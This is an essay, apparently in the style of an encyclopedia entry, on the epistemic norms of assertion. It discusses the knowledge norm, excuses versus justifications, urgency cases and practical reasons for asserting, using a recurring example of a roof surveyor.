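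Turri has criticised aspects of the experiments by Kneer and by Reuter and Brössel, and Graham allows that new studies with different questions could overturn the present picture. In most of these experiments, the participants were Americans recruited online.

### Good assertions and permitted assertions

In 2014 Turri himself suggested a compromise in which knowledge might set the standard for a *good* assertion, while belief or justified belief set the standard for a *permissible* one. In his example, you are queuing in a government office when an older woman with an aching hip asks to swap tickets, which would make you wait about ten minutes longer. It would be good to agree and rather bad to refuse, but you would be within your rights to refuse. An assertion that falls short of knowledge could likewise be bad but permissible. Turri gave up the proposal because the work on excuse validation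 convinced him that reasonable false assertions were not genuine counterexamples to the knowledge norm and that no compromise was needed.

Graham thinks the later experiments make the compromise attractive again. People usually make assertions to pass on knowledge and ask questions to get it. This explains why "How do you know?" is a natural response to an assertion, and why participants who know the inventory is wrong say Maria shouldn't mention the watch. It doesn't show that people forbid every assertion that falls short of knowledge.

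Defenders can reply that surveys show only which rule people enforce. Williamson claims that the knowledge norm is constitutive, meaning that it defines assertion as the rules of a game define the game. Graham accepts that a community might enforce a more lenient rule than the constitutive one, just as basketball referees rarely enforce the rules against contact. The experiments therefore may not refute the knowledge norm. But when the family decides what to think of the surveyor, it will apply the rule that people hold one another to, and the evidence so far suggests that this rule requires good reasons but not truth. By that rule, she was permitted to tell them that the roof was safe. The family did not get the knowledge they wanted, but the seller owes them a defence and the surveyor does not.

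## Excuse as doing what a norm-follower would do

If the knowledge norm defines assertion, as Williamson claims, the surveyor with the forged report violated it, even if people treat her leniently. Defenders of the norm then have to explain why she is not to blame. Many of them also think that one should believe only what one knows, which makes it hard for them to explain how her belief that the roof was safe could be reasonable. Brown (2016), in *Blame and wrongdoing*, considers the idea that a false belief excuses someone when the belief itself breaks no norm. On that view, if knowledge is the norm of belief, no false belief could excuse anyone, because every false belief breaks the norm. Some defenders hold that evidence consists only of truths and that one should believe only what one's evidence entails. They can't appeal to her evidence either, because truths never entail a falsehood.

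Williamson's solution is to ask what a person who normally follows the norm would have done in the surveyor's place.

### Norms that come from other norms

The account comes from Williamson's *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios* (2014), a talk at MIT that later became a book chapter. He begins with norms in general and turns to epistemology afterwards. In his view a norm typically generates two weaker norms, which Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, sets out schematically. For promising, the three norms are:

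- The original norm (Williamson's "primary" norm): keep your promises.
- The character norm (his "secondary" norm): be the sort of person who keeps promises.
- The conduct norm (his "tertiary" norm): do what that sort of person would do in the situation at hand.

Williamson reasons that if it is bad to break a promise, it is also in some way bad to lack the disposition to keep promises, or to fail to act as someone with that disposition would. But these further norms have less force than the original. In most countries, for example, a person who has no respect for the law but never happens to break it has committed no offence.

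A habitual promise-breaker who behaves well for once satisfies the conduct norm without satisfying the character norm. The reverse is impossible on Williamson's definitions, because if a woman is the sort of person who keeps promises, whatever she does is trivially something that such a person would do. This consequence leads to the main objection to the account.

According to Williamson, a person who violates the original norm has an excuse if she satisfies the conduct norm, and usually a much better one if she satisfies the character norm too. The man whose car broke down on the way to the airport has an excuse, because he set off as a promise-keeper would have. But Williamson calls him "blameless but not justified", since he did not keep his promise and the conduct norm matters only as a means to keeping promises.

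Williamson uses "justified" here for anyone who complies with the norm, whereas a justification in Austin's sense may rest on a more important norm. Two examples from Brown show how Austin's kind of justification differs from an excuse. A guest who leaves the dinner table early to save the Queen from a terrorist attack breaks a rule of etiquette, but something more important overrides that rule. A doctor who gives a patient blood that a malevolent nurse has poisoned is blameless, although she breaks a norm that nothing overrides. Williamson's account of excuses is meant for people like the doctor.

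### The stopped clock and the brain in a vat

Boult describes two standard test cases in *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*. Ed, like Jones in Schechter's example, gets the right time from a stopped clock that he had good reason to trust. In the second case, somebody has recently removed Dave's brain, put it in a vat and connected it to a machine that supplies his experiences. It still looks to Dave as if he has hands, so he goes on believing that he does.

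Neither man knows what he believes, so both violate a knowledge norm of belief. Many philosophers find this verdict hard to accept, especially for Dave. Stewart Cohen argued in 1984 that if a demon deceived us all, we would still have every reason for our beliefs that we have now, and that it would be clearly false to say those beliefs could not be justified. Cohen was attacking the theory that a justified belief must come from a reliable process, but his argument also applies to the view that a justified belief must be knowledge.

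Williamson replies that Ed and Dave have excuses. Someone who normally believes only what he knows will trust a good clock, and his eyes when nothing seems wrong. Ed and Dave do the same. We approve of them because they satisfy the conduct norm, and we mistake our approval for a sign that they satisfy the original norm. The surveyor who read a convincing report and rang the firm to check it also did what a careful speaker would do.

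Williamson does not offer this as a theory of all excuses. He says in a footnote that being distraught with grief is an excuse "of a quite different kind", and that excuses are too various for a neat classification. A grieving widow who tells a caller the wrong date for the funeral, without looking it up, has not done what a careful speaker would do, but nobody would blame her. To refute the account, a critic therefore has to find someone who satisfies the conduct norm and has no excuse, not just someone who has a different kind of excuse.

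### Reckless believers

Jessica Brown describes such people in her 2018 book *Fallibilism*. In a case that Heil quotes, Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport, and both normally believe only what they know. Anna often drives the route and has never known it to take more than an hour. She allows an hour and a half, but a pile-up on the motorway blocks the whole town. Bertrand hardly ever drives the route and makes no effort to find out how long it takes. While chatting up a colleague at his office Christmas party, he decides out of wishful thinking that half an hour will do, which would not have been enough even in normal traffic.

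Anna has an excuse for her false belief, but Bertrand seems to have none. Williamson's account nevertheless excuses him. Bertrand satisfies the character norm, since a person can lapse once and still have the general disposition, and anyone who satisfies the character norm automatically satisfies the conduct norm.

The same reasoning would excuse the careless surveyor if, in twenty years, she had climbed onto every other roof before giving an opinion. She would still be the sort of person who says only what she knows, so whatever she told the family would be something such a person might say. That can't be enough for an excuse, because what she told them about this roof was still a guess, even if they may think better of her for those twenty years.

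Williamson anticipated the difficulty, writing that even the best of us can have a "blip" and that his condition may therefore be "unhelpfully weak". Brown considers several ways of strengthening the conduct norm and finds none plausible.

Heil thinks that the fault lies in the character norm, because it refers to one general disposition to comply. People can have such a disposition in different ways. A monk may stay cool-headed because he meditates and accepts his fate, and an apathetic man because nothing has ever upset him. Similarly, people come to know things by looking, by listening to reliable witnesses and by working out proofs, and they may be good at one of these and bad at another. Heil imagines a mathematician who is short-sighted, gullible and prone to mishearing, but excellent at proofs. When a colleague interrupts him during a proof, he mixes up two variables without noticing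 and ends up believing a false theorem. Heil thinks that the mathematician has an excuse, and that his bad eyesight is irrelevant to it.

On Heil's revised account, a believer has an excuse only if she forms her belief in a particular way that yields knowledge in normal conditions, and does what someone disposed to gain knowledge in that way would do. Anna generalises from many past journeys, which is normally a way of knowing how long the next one will take. Bertrand has no excuse, because he believes through wishful thinking, which is not a way of knowing anything. The mathematician who gullibly believes a rumour also cannot cite his skill at proofs as an excuse, because he did not form this belief by using that skill.

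This also gives the right answer about the careless surveyor. She cannot find out whether a particular roof is sound by inferring it from the fact that most roofs are, and her record with ladders is irrelevant because she did not use one. But Heil needs to say more about how to describe a person's method. The mathematician has an excuse if his method was proof, but perhaps not if it was proof with the variables mixed up, since nobody gains knowledge that way. Bertrand has no excuse if his method was wishful thinking, but he might claim that it was estimating a journey time, which he normally does quite well. We know which descriptions to choose because we already know whom we want to excuse, so Heil's account does not yet explain these judgements, though it may well organise them correctly.

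### Having a disposition and using it

Williamson uses his own case of a lapse to argue that satisfying the conduct norm does not justify a belief. Connie is disposed to avoid contradictions, but a device scrambles her working memory, and she comes to believe that 179 both is and is not prime. She satisfies the conduct norm, because she has the right disposition and so counts as doing what someone with that disposition would do, but nobody thinks her belief is justified.

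Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, objects that this depends on a careless statement of the norm. A fragile glass in protective packaging is still fragile, but the packaging keeps it from breaking when someone drops it. Similarly, the scrambler keeps Connie from exercising her disposition to avoid contradictions. A pianist may improve her Chopin by asking what Vladimir Horowitz would do, but she wants to know what he would do when displaying his skill, not when he has stage fright. Dykstra concludes that the conduct norm should require people to manifest a disposition to comply with the original norm. Connie does not manifest one, so her case leaves open whether satisfying the norm justifies a belief or only excuses it.

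The restatement helps Williamson by dealing with Bertrand more simply than Heil's account does, because wishful thinking does not manifest a disposition to know. But it also removes one of Williamson's arguments for classifying Dave as merely excused. Dave, unlike Connie, is using his abilities exactly as he should, and Dykstra leaves it open whether that makes his belief justified. Connie also loses this kind of excuse, which seems right. If we excuse her, we do so because of what the device did to her, and her defence resembles the widow's more than Ed's.

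### Whether an excuse is enough for Dave

Some critics think "excused" is too grudging a word for someone who has done everything right from his own point of view. Boult calls this the "excuses are not enough" objection and illustrates it with an example from Marcia Baron. A colleague tells a woman that nobody blames her for leaving a task undone, since she had given birth a few weeks earlier. If the task was never hers, she will not be entirely happy to hear that she has an excuse, because she will want to say that she did nothing wrong.

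Williamson can answer that his kind of excuse reflects well on the person who has it. Boult thinks this is not yet true, because people can satisfy the conduct norm by accident. Suppose Bill has promised you some money, but you and Mary are perfectly disguised as each other, and he gives the money to Mary. A promise-keeper would have done the same. But Bill deserves no credit for it, because he was not thinking of his promise and simply felt like handing over the money.

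Requiring Bill to satisfy the character norm as well would solve this problem, but it would exclude people who deserve an excuse. A reforming promise-breaker who does everything right for the first time is not yet the sort of person who keeps promises, but he still deserves an excuse if he breaks his promise because the car breaks down. An account that excused only people like Dave would also look designed to save the knowledge norm.

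Boult's solution is to make the conduct norm more demanding by requiring a believer to use some real cognitive competence. At a minimum this means an ability such as good eyesight or memory, which small children have too. Sometimes it also means a trait such as open-mindedness or conscientiousness, which involves caring about the truth. Nobody exercises a competence by accident, and exercising one is to a person's credit even when it leads her to make a mistake. So Dave's excuse reflects well on him, though he still lacks knowledge.

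Boult admits that part of the explanation works only for beliefs, because good eyesight has no obvious counterpart in ethics. Williamson, by contrast, had hoped to derive epistemic excuses from a general account of norms. This limitation probably matters little for assertion. A speaker needs both competence in finding things out and the restraint not to speak before she has done so, and restraint is as much a moral trait as an intellectual one.

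Even with these repairs, critics can complain that "excuse" lumps together people who deserve different assessments. Larrauri Pertierra (2026), in *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms*, modifies Williamson's framework to answer this complaint. He warns, however, that if defenders of the knowledge norm divide excuses too finely, they may no longer be able to explain away the intuition that Dave's belief is justified. He argues that they can avoid this by preserving a principle about excuses on which the explanation depends. If he is right, they can concede that much more can be said for Dave than for the widow, without conceding that Dave complied with the norm.

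### Littlejohn's defence of the distinction

The accounts so far try to say what makes an excuse good. Littlejohn thinks that defenders of the knowledge norm can justify the distinction between excuse and justification without such an account, by looking at action. *A justification for excuses* (Littlejohn), his reply to Brown, gives the example of Agnes, who uses force against a man who is attacking her. Someone else, with the same information and good character, uses force against a man who only appears to be attacking. Bystanders who know the facts should help Agnes but stop the other defender, because an innocent man does not lose his right to be left alone by looking dangerous. The two defenders are equally admirable, but only Agnes acted permissibly. Littlejohn therefore distinguishes judging a response from judging the person who responds. He can agree with Cohen that Dave is as justified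 a believer as we are, while denying that Dave's belief is justified.

The bystander test applies to assertions too. Someone who knew that the report was forged ought to interrupt the surveyor, and someone who knew that a similar report was genuine ought to let her finish. The two assertions therefore differ, however careful the surveyor was. Critics may reply that the bystander interrupts only to prevent harm, as he would if her words were about to set off an avalanche, so the interruption does not show that she broke a rule of assertion. The self-defence case is stronger because someone infringes one of the innocent man's rights. It is much less clear whether a hearer has a comparable right not to be told falsehoods.

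Critics often argue that Dave cannot be merely excused because he is nothing like people who are drugged, brainwashed or insane. Littlejohn answers that most of these people are exempt, whereas an excuse usually requires a competent person to have used her competence well. Someone who drinks petrol from a cocktail glass may say indignantly that he had every reason to think it was gin. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath take this indignation as a sign that he is offering a justification. Littlejohn thinks the drinker would need the same facts for an excuse, since we would not excuse him if he had ignored the smell.

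Speakers would still need excuses under a more lenient norm. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, defends Williamson's argument that we can be in almost any condition without being in a position to know that we are. A woman who warms up very slowly over a morning will at some point feel cold without being in a position to know it, because a moment later she would still believe she felt cold when she no longer did. If this holds for feelings, it presumably holds for having good evidence. A speaker could then break even the reasonable-belief norm without being able to tell, and she would need an excuse. So critics of the knowledge norm must also distinguish complying with a norm from being blameless, and the remaining dispute is about which norm people are excused for breaking.

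### Meeting expectations

Littlejohn sketches his own account, based on John Gardner's idea that a person with an excuse has lived up to our expectations. These are expectations about what people ought to do, not predictions. If Littlejohn's friends predict that he will miss dinner, their prediction does not oblige them to excuse him. A person meets the expectations if she is moved by the right considerations, makes sensible trade-offs between them and handles risk well. Someone who wants to be rude, but chooses a remark that is unlikely to offend, may do just what a polite person would do. If the remark does offend, she has no excuse, because of her motive. Someone who returns a borrowed book by the less reliable of two couriers, for no good reason, is open to blame even if the book arrives.

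Brown asks how probable it must be that one is complying with a norm before one can be excused for breaking it. A probability of 0.52 seems too low and 0.99 too high. Littlejohn replies that the threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose it is wrong to degree *a* to believe something one is not in a position to know, and wrong to degree *b* not to believe something one is in a position to know. If *p* is the probability that one is in a position to know, believing has an expected wrongness of (1 − *p*)*a* and not believing has an expected wrongness of *pb*. Believing is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If the first is three times as bad as the second, the threshold is 0.75.

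The formula suits assertion well. When the surveyor says that a roof is safe without knowing it, *a* is large, because people will sleep under that roof. Silence would normally do some harm, since the family needs an answer, but she can easily wait until she has inspected the roof, so *b* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. Her general impression of roofs falls far short of that threshold. In the forged-report case, she has strong evidence that she knows, and refusing to answer would also be a failure.

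### Whether complying is enough for justification

Williamson and Littlejohn treat a belief that complies with the norm as justified. Fassio (2019), in *Justification, Conformity, and the Norm of Belief*, argues that compliance is not enough. In one of his examples, Ramon drives through a crossroads without looking at the traffic lights, which happen to be green. In another, Elena promises to be in London on Monday, makes no effort to get there, and happens to be there anyway. Both do what the relevant norm requires, but neither can fully defend what they did. Fassio also cites the English judgment that gave rise to the *Dadson* doctrine. The court held that a man was not justified in shooting someone because he did not know, when he fired, that the other had committed a felony. Fassio concludes that a justified act must be right and done for good enough reasons.

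Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, discusses a dispute between the legal theorists Gardner and Andrew Simester about which reasons are the right ones to act for. *Justification as excuse plus* contains an alternative, on which a person is justified only if she has an undefeated reason to act and would have had an excuse if that reason had been missing. Ramon fails this test because he would have had no excuse if the lights had been red.

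Fassio's argument weakens the case for a knowledge norm, but it does not threaten Williamson's account of excuses. If justification requires more than complying with the norm, knowledge might be what justifies a belief even though the norm demands only truth. The argument has more force for assertion than for belief, because someone who knows something already believes it in a respectable way but can assert it for any reason. Suppose the surveyor has inspected a sound roof and knows it is safe, but tells the family so only because the seller has paid her to say it whatever she found. She complies with the knowledge norm, but she would have said the same about a rotten roof and would have had no excuse for doing so.

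### From belief to assertion

Most of these arguments concern belief. The examples of Brown's drivers, Heil's mathematician, Connie and Dave all involve false beliefs, and Boult, Dykstra, Fassio and Larrauri Pertierra all write about the norm of belief. But Williamson's framework is meant to apply to any norm, and Heil says it can be used to defend the knowledge norm of assertion. A philosopher speaking at the University of Michigan suspected that epistemologists had been too quick to borrow the distinction between justification and excuse from ethics and law. That worry is less serious for assertion, which is an act and so closer to the cases lawyers developed the distinction for.

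The main points carry over to assertion, but a speaker has more choices than a believer. Ed can hardly decide not to believe a clock that seems to be working, but he can easily decide what to tell other people, and he can add "by the kitchen clock" if someone has a train to catch. A person who follows the norm of assertion will therefore sometimes hedge or keep quiet about things she properly believes. A speaker can also violate the norm even when all her beliefs are proper, by asserting something she knows she has no grounds for. Ignorance cannot excuse her then, because she isn't ignorant of anything relevant.

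### Threats and bribes

This is the usual position of someone who speaks under pressure. Suppose the surveyor has not looked at the roof, and the seller threatens to burn down her office unless she tells the family that the roof is safe. She tells them, knowing that she has no idea whether it is. Such a threat can easily make her say that the roof is safe without making her believe it.

She might still have Williamson's kind of excuse as he words it, because she is normally a careful speaker, and a person can be normally careful without being careful under threat. But on that wording Bertrand also has an excuse, and she would have one even if the seller had offered her £5,000 instead of threatening her. Each of the repairs removes the excuse in all three cases, because saying whatever the seller wants is not a way of speaking from knowledge in normal conditions and exercises no competence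 in finding out the truth.

The surveyor's case differs from an example of Heil's, in which a security guard has a duty to prevent theft from an electronics shop but is entirely excused if a group of heavily armed robbers confronts him. Heil uses the guard to show that excuses belong to abnormal conditions, and a threat of arson is abnormal too. However, the guard probably cannot stop the robbers whatever he does, whereas the surveyor can comply with the norm by saying nothing. If we excuse her, it is because we do not expect people to comply at such great risk. That may be a good reason to excuse her, but it has nothing to do with whether she acted as a norm-follower would.

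There are exceptions. If she had consulted the convincing forgery before the seller threatened her, she would have the same excuse as she would without the threat. Heil also points out that someone disposed to follow one norm can be sensitive to others. A conscientious speaker might say what the seller demands if the alternative were bad enough, but she would then be claiming sufficient reason to speak, which is a justification.

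Otherwise she needs an excuse of another kind. Williamson's remark about grief allows for one, and Littlejohn suggests that fear might excuse, though he doubts that any simple formula covers both fear and honest mistakes. Such an excuse would have to rest on the threat, either on its effect on her judgement or on the harm she would have faced by refusing. If she took the £5,000, she was probably not afraid, and refusing would have left her no worse off than she was before the offer.

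## When other reasons outweigh the lack of warrant

A speaker can also admit that she lacked warrant and argue that she had good enough reason to speak anyway. Unlike a plea of ignorance or fear, this defence is a justification. In Williamson's standard example, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), someone at a railway station shouts "That is your train" to a traveller who has only moments to catch it. The speaker knows that she does not know whether it is his train, but it probably is.

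Williamson thinks this does not refute the knowledge norm but shows only that norms "not specific to assertion" can override it, as he had already said about urgent cases in *Knowing and Asserting* (1996). In the book's next sentence, which Carter quotes in *Assertion, Uniqueness and Epistemic Hypocrisy*, Williamson adds that these other norms "do not give me warrant". So the speaker was right to shout even though she lacked warrant for what she shouted.

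Philosophers who reject the knowledge norm can say much the same about their own norms. Kvanvig says in *Norms of Assertion* that all parties to the debate accept that such norms are defeasible, and that breaking one is "a legitimate cost" if someone's life is at stake. But philosophers who reject the knowledge norm need not agree that the speaker on the platform breaks a norm.

### Three readings of the shout

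The shout has at least three readings, and each gives the speaker a different defence.

| Reading | Does she break the norm? | Her defence | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | Yes, for good enough reason | Justification | The traveller can fairly complain "You didn't know that", and she has to answer by pointing to the hurry |
| Lower standard | No, because urgency reduces the warrant she needs | She needs none | He has no complaint once he learns that she had the best evidence anyone could get in time |
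| Guess | No, because she asserts nothing | Nullification | Both of them understand that she is guessing, and "How do you know?" would be an absurd reply |

Some existing theories support the lower-standard reading. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldberg holds that the warrant a speaker needs depends partly on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably assume about their interests, the information they need and its likely quality. Two people watching the train doors close both know that nobody has time to check, so the speaker may need less warrant. Ishani Maitra and Brian Weatherson propose that you may assert something only if acting as if it were true is the right thing for you to do. If the speaker would be right to jump on the train in the traveller's place, only a small further assumption is needed to permit the shout.

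In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that the standard is often low even when nobody is in a hurry. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner and 25% likely that he will bring Chinese. Asked what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." They find his answer ordinary. They hold that speakers should say what they believe, that belief can be weak, and that both assertion and belief involve a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. The speaker on the platform would be more likely to be right if she shouted "That is one of this morning's trains," but that would not help the traveller. On this view she needs no defence, as long as she thinks it is his train.

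Another of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples is the best model for the guess reading. A game-show contestant says that she does not know when the Seven Years' War started, and the host tells her to guess. "The war started in 1760," she says. Turri describes the usual assumption that guessing and asserting have different norms. On that assumption, the contestant has not broken the norm of assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that anyone who says her answer is not an assertion needs a way to distinguish guesses from assertions that does not already rely on their norms, and they know of none.

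Whichever side is right, the contestant has said that she doesn't know, while the speaker on the platform has given the traveller no such warning. He may well be running partly because he supposes that she has read the departure board. If adding "I'm only guessing" would have made him hesitate, he did not take her words as a guess.

The shout is also not shorthand for "That is probably your train". Mandelkern and Dorst point out that "I think that Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds normal, whereas "Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds wrong. If "Joe will win" contained an unspoken "I think", the two sentences should sound equally good.

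A different problem for defenders of the outweighing reading is that their explanation is too easy to give. Carter compares it to a recipe. Whenever a critic describes a good assertion made without knowledge, the defender finds some other norm that the speaker satisfied and says this is why the assertion seems proper. To avoid this charge, defenders need evidence that the speaker really broke a norm.

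An experiment might show whether other reasons can outweigh a lack of warrant. Very few of Kneer's participants accepted Carlos's assertion about an airport gate when he had only a hunch. A researcher could repeat the study with the gate about to close. If participants now accepted the assertion but agreed that Carlos had broken a rule, that would favour the view that other reasons outweighed his lack of warrant. If they accepted it and denied that he had broken a rule, that would favour the view that urgency lowers the standard for assertion. If they denied that he had told the passenger which gate it was, that would favour the view that he was only guessing. The researcher would have to let participants say that Carlos broke a rule but was blameless, since people tend to deny violations that they think excusable.

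### Urgency and stakes

The lower-standard reading has another problem: emergencies usually involve high stakes as well as little time, and high stakes seem to raise the standard. Greenberg's *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* discusses Brown's example of Sally, who has checked the timetable and believes that the next train is an express. She would prefer an express, but a slow train would be no disaster, so her evidence is good enough for her to board. Then a stranger tells her that it is crucial for him to catch an express. Brown thinks Sally may no longer be in a position to tell him flatly that the next train is an express.

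Someone who thinks that urgency lowers the standard therefore has to explain why it outweighs the high stakes on the platform. A natural answer is that the standard depends on comparing the harm of saying something false with the harm of saying nothing. Sally can tell the stranger to ask a guard, so she does little harm by holding back. The speaker on the platform has no such option, and if she says nothing, the traveller misses a train that is probably his.

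This answer works, but a standard that changes with every advantage and disadvantage of speaking no longer measures only the speaker's warrant. It is close to a judgment about whether she should speak at all. Someone who adopts it will give her the same advice as someone who thinks other reasons can outweigh a lack of warrant. They will disagree only about whether she has anything to answer for afterwards.

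### Whether to say it and whether it is so

Whether the speaker was right to shout is a separate question from whether she had warrant. On the same evidence, she has a weak reason to shout if another train leaves in ten minutes and a strong one if this is the last train before Christmas, because the traveller then has more to lose. But his greater need doesn't make it more likely that this is his train.

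It can be foolish to express a well-supported belief and sensible to express an unsupported one. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* describes a man who has excellent grounds for thinking a friend stupid, and who tries to compliment the friend by telling him so. The assertion is a foolish way to achieve that aim. The paper also describes a patient who cannot stop believing that people are following him, though he can see that he has no reason to believe it. It is sensible for him to tell his therapist that he still believes it, because he wants her help in getting rid of the belief.

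Practical benefits, threats and fees can therefore be reasons to say something without being evidence for it. The seller's £5,000 is a reason for the surveyor to say that the roof is safe, but it isn't evidence that the roof is safe.

In exceptional cases, believing or saying something helps to make it true. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* gives the example of a man facing a mugger, whose belief that he will keep his wallet may help him to resist successfully. Similarly, an instructor who tells a nervous climber "You'll get up this" may improve the climber's chances by saying it. The effect of speaking is relevant evidence in the climber's case, but not for a claim such as "The beam is sound", because saying that does not strengthen the beam.

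Philosophers have debated the underlying issue mainly for belief. Suppose someone offers the surveyor a prize for believing that the roof is safe. Most people feel that the prize is the wrong kind of reason for the belief. Pamela Hieronymi, in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), explains this by asking which question a consideration bears on. To believe that the roof is safe is to have settled the question of whether it is. The prize bears on whether the belief would be good to have, but not on whether the roof is safe, so the surveyor cannot settle that question by thinking about the prize.

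Thomas Kelly, in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), argues that whether evidence gives us reason to believe something does not depend on our goals. Someone who wants to see a film may much prefer not to find out how it ends. If a friend blurts out the ending, she has reason to believe him, even though the belief serves none of her goals and frustrates one of them. If reasons for belief came from our goals, it would be hard to explain why she has this reason.

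Unlike belief, assertion is an action that a speaker can simply decide to perform. The benefits of saying something are therefore the right kind of reason for asserting it, since they bear on whether to say it. They are the wrong kind of reason only if the speaker offers them as warrant, because warrant concerns whether what she says is true.

Susanna Rinard's *No Exception for Belief* (2017) argues that we should judge what to believe the same way we judge what to do, and that practical considerations can therefore make a belief rational. If a belief would do a person a great deal of good and no harm, it is odd to insist that she ought not to have it just because the evidence points the other way. Rinard can still explain why evidence normally matters, since people usually do better with beliefs that fit it. The difficulty of believing something on demand does not refute her view, because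 people can often bring about a state indirectly when they cannot simply choose it.

If Rinard is right, the surveyor may sometimes have good reason to believe that the roof is safe without having much evidence. She still would not know that it is safe, so the knowledge norm would forbid her to assert it. The reasonable-belief norm might not, because if "reasonable" covers practical reasons, a large enough benefit from holding a belief could give a speaker warrant to assert it. Defenders of that norm can avoid this result by explicitly tying reasonableness to evidence, and the family's interests are a good reason to do so. The family asks a surveyor because her beliefs about roofs are usually a good guide to their condition. If she believed the roof was safe because the belief was useful, they would learn nothing about the roof from hearing it.

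### Greenberg's case against a special norm

If assertion is an action, it may not need a norm of its own. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* concludes that assertion has no purely epistemic norm, only practical norms that vary with the speaker's aims. Greenberg reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument.

The first premise is that a sincere speaker acts on her belief in what she says, at least whenever it is appropriate to criticise her for lacking knowledge or evidence. If a tourist asks you the way to the station and you say it is round the corner, you say so partly because you believe it. The second premise is that people should not act on epistemically faulty beliefs, whatever the action. Greenberg's example is Theresa May's decision to call an early general election in 2017. A critic could say that she did not need a larger majority, or that she lacked sufficient evidence that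 she would win one. The complaint about evidence is still a criticism of what she did, just as "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know it" is a criticism of what a speaker did.

Greenberg leaves open whether a faulty belief is one that is false, unjustified or short of knowledge. The dispute between the knowledge, truth and reasonable-belief norms can therefore continue as a dispute about action in general. Mona Simion objects that the norm of assertion is genuinely epistemic, while a rule against acting on faulty beliefs merely mentions something epistemic. She compares it to a rule against dancing to songs you don't know. Greenberg replies that such a rule is enough to explain why we criticise unwarranted assertions.

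His view makes little difference to the case of the careless surveyor in the base version, who acted on a faulty belief when she answered the family. She was negligent, like a builder who walks clients across a floor he has not tested.

It makes more difference to the speaker on the platform, whose defence now depends on what she believes. If she firmly believes that the train is the traveller's, she is acting on a belief that falls short of knowledge. But Greenberg allows the required warrant to vary with what is at stake in each action. He handles Sally's case this way, since boarding the train and advising the stranger have different stakes for her. If the required warrant can also vary with urgency, the speaker's belief may be good enough to act on, in which case she has nothing to justify.

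Suppose instead that she believes only that it is *probably* his train. This belief is well founded, so she is not acting on a faulty belief. But she asserts more than she believes, which makes her assertion insincere, and Greenberg treats insincere assertions separately. He thinks that criticising an insincere speaker for lacking knowledge is out of place, and that anything wrong with her assertion comes from practical norms, such as the norm against deception. On this view, she would have to justify misleading the traveller about how sure she was.

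For the same reason, Greenberg rejects the outweighing reading for outright lies. He thinks it very strange to say that someone who lies to a murderer at the door broke the knowledge norm for a good reason. If anything counts against the lie, it is the deception, and the speaker's lack of knowledge is irrelevant.

This is convincing for his own examples, such as a man who says that his lottery ticket didn't win in order to get rid of somebody who wants it. It is less convincing for a surveyor who has no opinion about the roof and bluffs. The family would tell her, "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know." Greenberg could answer that they are complaining of deception, because she pretended to know. But she deceived them about her warrant, so they still have to mention her ignorance to explain what she did wrong, and his account mostly relabels their complaint.

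### The surveyor in the burning house

Suppose the surveyor is on the top floor with the family when a fire breaks out below. They can go down the stairs, which are filling with smoke, or climb through a skylight and cross the roof to the house next door. The mother asks whether the roof is safe. The surveyor has no better grounds for thinking it is safe than in the base version, but she can see that the stairs are dangerous. She says, "The roof is safe."

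She still lacks warrant, but she no longer has a free afternoon for an inspection, and silence may cost lives. The emergency justifies her assertion if all of the following conditions hold:

- Her evidence supports the route, even though it does not support the assertion. She must have good reason to think the roof less dangerous than the stairs. If she has no idea which is worse, she has reason to say something, but no reason to say this.
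- Nobody can find out more in time. If the father could put his head through the skylight and test the boards, she should tell him to do so.
- She has no honest alternative that would work as well.
- The harm she can expect to prevent is greater than the harm she risks by sounding more certain than she is.
- She speaks for these reasons. If she says it because the seller has paid her to praise the roof, the fire does not justify her, for much the same reason that green lights do not justify Ramon, who never looked at them.

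One of Carter's examples suggests a way to check the condition about the route. Nina hears from an adoption agency that a husky is safe with children and tells her friend Irene, who adopts it. Nina wants a husky too, but she would not have adopted one without more conclusive evidence. Carter thinks that Irene could fairly criticise Nina, because a hearer expects a speaker to be willing to rely on what she says. He calls Nina's behaviour epistemic hypocrisy. The family can check whether the surveyor relies on what she tells them, because she is trapped in the same house. If she says that the roof is safe and then runs for the stairs, either her evidence did not favour the roof or she did not care what it favoured.

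### Why "probably safe" might not do

The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet. Saying "probably" takes less than a second, so lack of time cannot explain why the surveyor leaves it out. To meet the condition, she must expect the family to respond worse to a hedged answer.

According to Mandelkern and Dorst, a hearer normally infers from "I think so" that the speaker does not know, and "probably" can express a mere best guess. In an election with five candidates, a speaker can naturally say "Probably Joe" even if Joe has only a 45% chance of winning. A frightened family that hears "probably" from a surveyor might therefore stop to argue, or take the stairs because they are familiar.

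Let *r* be the chance that someone dies if the family crosses the roof carefully, and *s* the chance that someone dies if they take the stairs. Suppose they will certainly cross the roof if she calls it "safe", but if she says "probably safe" they will cross carefully with probability *h* and otherwise take the stairs. Calling the roof "safe" adds a risk *c*, because people who think a roof is safe may all cross it at once instead of going singly along the wall. The risk is then *r* + *c* if she says "safe" and *hr* + (1 − *h*)*s* if she says "probably safe". Saying "safe" is less risky when *c* is less than (1 − *h*)(*s* − *r*).

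If *s* is 0.6, *r* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.7, the flat answer is safer as long as carelessness adds less than 0.15 to the risk. She gains nothing by overstating if the family would also cross the roof on hearing "probably" (so that *h* is 1), or if the stairs are no more dangerous than the roof.

The family's ability to decide for themselves matters as well as the number of lives saved. If they would otherwise panic and take the stairs, the surveyor helps them by sounding certain. But suppose the father has a bad leg. If she said the roof was "probably" safe, he would reasonably decide that he is more likely to survive the smoke than a climb. She takes that decision away from him by calling the roof safe without qualification.

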